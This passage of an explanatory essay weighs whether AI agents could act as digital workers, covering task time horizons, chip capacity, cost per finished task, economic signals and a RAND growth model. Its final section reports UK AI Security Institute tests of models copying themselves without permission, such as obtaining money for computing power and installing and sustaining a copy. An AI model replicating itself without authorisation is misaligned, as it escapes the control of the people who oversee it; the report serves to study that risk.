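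In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that the time horizon makes AI look far more capable than it is. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the models' general test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

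Naam is right that real work is much harder for agents than the tests, but the size of the gap depends on the success rate he chose. Extending the trend between OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success and a little over two hours at 50%. An agent that succeeds only 46% of the time can still be useful. If it attempts a three-hour task and a person needs 15 minutes to check the result, it saves more than an hour on average. But it can't replace the person, who has to find the failures and do those tasks.

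Present AI systems therefore partly meet the breadth condition for self-contained software tasks but don't meet it for whole jobs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates in a separate study that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly thanks to AI, but people still direct the research. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

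Present robots don't meet the breadth condition for physical work. Factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most repeat a few fixed movements, such as welding the same joint. No robot on sale can do a plumber's job in an unfamiliar house. Once a robot can, manufacturing capacity might not be the main obstacle. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year if companies converted them, which they wouldn't do until the robots could do the work.

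### How many workers the chips could run

Trammell and Korinek's estimate of 10 million virtual researchers was for the Nvidia chips of early 2026. If the stock of chips has kept doubling every ten months, it could run about 20 million virtual researchers by December, provided the software is as capable and efficient as the human brain.

Chips can also work day and night, so 20 million virtual workers could put in as many hours as about 88 million people, or one for every 40 human workers. After five more doublings, which would take a little over four years, they could put in nearly as many hours as the human workforce. The estimate leaves out chips from other companies, such as those Google designs for itself. But companies already use much of this computing power for other things, including training new models and answering customers' questions.

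The assumption about software matters much more than either of these adjustments. Trammell and Korinek divide the chips' computing power by the brain's, which gives the number of brains the hardware could imitate if someone knew how to write the program. Fast enough chips can't provide a digital bookkeeper without software that can keep books. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, as higher estimates suggest, the December figure falls from 20 million to 2 million, and less efficient software would lower it further.

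AI use at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much computation today's agents need. In October 2026, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of running a chip at about $2 an hour, so $2,400 would pay for 50 chips running around the clock. The actual number is probably lower because OpenAI's prices have to cover more than chips. If each researcher uses between 10 and 50 chips, the December stock could support between 400,000 and 2 million human researchers who use AI this heavily. By comparison, Trammell and Korinek's estimate implies roughly one H100-type chip per virtual researcher.

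This comparison shows why the number of chips doesn't directly give the number of workers. It doesn't prove that software is 10 to 50 times less efficient than the brain, since one researcher may be running many agents, each on a different task. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) treats the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can run as highly speculative and varies it a thousandfold.

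Present AI systems partly meet the condition that the number of digital workers can grow with investment. Investment is increasing the number of chips very quickly, but most of the workers those chips could run don't exist yet.

### The price of a finished task

Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price per token can fall while the price of a finished task rises, or the reverse, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed.

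Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in ten. A newer model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 2 million tokens per attempt, because it tests its work and corrects mistakes. It succeeds eight times in ten. For either model, a person spends $30 worth of time checking each attempt.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
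| Price per attempt | $2 | $10 |
| Price per success, without checking | $20 | $12.50 |
| Price per success, with checking | $320 | $50 |

The newer model costs five times as much per attempt but less than a sixth as much per finished task, mainly because people spend less time checking failures. Because of that checking time, cheaper tokens alone would hardly lower the older model's cost per finished task, which would still be $300 if its tokens were free.

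The table assumes that an agent that fails a task might succeed if it tries again, which isn't always true. When METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has also tried to measure the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person, which it calls the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test, based on a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while some made no real progress.

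The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. An agent gets more improvement per dollar than a person on budgets below its horizon, and less on budgets above it. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, the result fits OpenAI's experience that agents are good at some parts of research and poor at others. A firm can save money by using agents for the easy improvements and still need people for the rest.

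At $2,400 a day, a whole job would cost $600,000 over 250 working days, nearly 40 times the $15,500 that a brain's worth of computation would cost in a year. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. When the company asked what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or four people on a team of ten. This doesn't mean the team could manage with agents alone, because the other six people would still have to choose the tasks and judge the results.

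Present AI systems therefore partly meet the condition on cost. Agents are already cheaper than people for many short software tasks that are easy to check. Nobody can compare the cost for whole jobs, because no agent does them without a person.

### Signs in the wider economy

Most American firms still report in the Census Bureau's regular survey that they don't use AI. If digital workers had begun to replace people on a large scale, most firms would presumably be using it.

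Programmers use AI heavily, and researchers have found a large increase in the code they produce but a much smaller increase in finished software. A bottleneck would explain this, because someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those tasks.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have found in payroll records that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by well over a tenth relative to other workers. AI could be the cause, since beginners tend to get the simple, clearly specified tasks that agents do best. But interest rates also rose sharply at about the time the decline began, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, so both may have contributed. Even if AI is entirely responsible, it could have reduced entry-level hiring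 as a good tool for experienced workers rather than as a worker itself.

Economic growth shows no sign of a new regime. American output still grows by a few percent a year, and some of that growth comes from building data centers, which adds to output before the chips inside are used. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that financial markets don't seem to be pricing in faster growth. People who expected to be much richer soon would want to borrow and spend more now, which would push up interest rates. With the preferences used earlier (a discount rate of 3% and an η of 2), lenders who confidently expected consumption to grow by 30% a year would demand interest of about 63%. Long-term American government bonds pay around 2 or 3% after inflation, so investors aren't betting on explosive growth, though they can be wrong.

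By this test, the predicted effect of digital workers on growth has not appeared. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it sounds, and Sytsma's model helps explain why. The model compares two possible futures for advanced economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people produce goods and do research but never works independently. In Agent World, AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones, and firms create more of them by investing in computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, varying assumptions such as how productive AI is and how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run.

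| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

In Tool World, AI adds so little to growth that an ordinary recession would hide the effect. In most simulations of Agent World, the economy grows noticeably faster within 10 to 15 years, so we couldn't tell from ordinary growth in the first few years which world we were in.

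A better early sign would be the share of research that AI does without people. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World in simulations where AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but where they make up more than 90%, its annual growth rate is at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. Present AI systems mostly fit Tool World because people still set the direction of research, though OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are starting to do some parts of the research alone.

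Even Agent World is far from explosive growth in the typical simulation. The average differs from the median because growth is extremely fast in a small number of runs. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power. The most important assumptions are how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run and what share of its output a society spends on computing. Sytsma lets this share range from 0.3%, roughly the rate in 2025, to a speculative 10%.

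These results are too optimistic in some ways, since Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, that the transition causes no unemployment or political backlash, and that no task in Agent World needs a human. If people and AI are complements, as studies of current systems suggest, Agent World would grow much more slowly. But the model stops in 2045, just as growth in some of its economies starts to accelerate.

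### Which kinds of copying already happen

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI models could copy themselves without permission. Its tests cover steps such as getting money to pay for computing power, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. Models could do very few of these steps in 2023, but by 2025 the best succeeded in more than half of the tests. The tests took place in controlled, simplified settings, where nobody was trying to stop the model. Completing all the steps in a row is also much harder than succeeding at them separately. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of eight steps would complete the whole sequence about one time in six.

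These results matter for security, but the economic argument doesn't depend on them, because people can start the copies themselves. When a researcher at OpenAI starts ten agents, ten copies of the same model go to work. The "self-replication" term in Sytsma's model likewise describes firms deploying more agents per unit of hardware as computing gets cheaper.

Owners already pay to copy AI systems on a huge scale, so that condition is met. The condition that machines can build all the machines they need is not met, because people still build and repair the chip plants and power stations.
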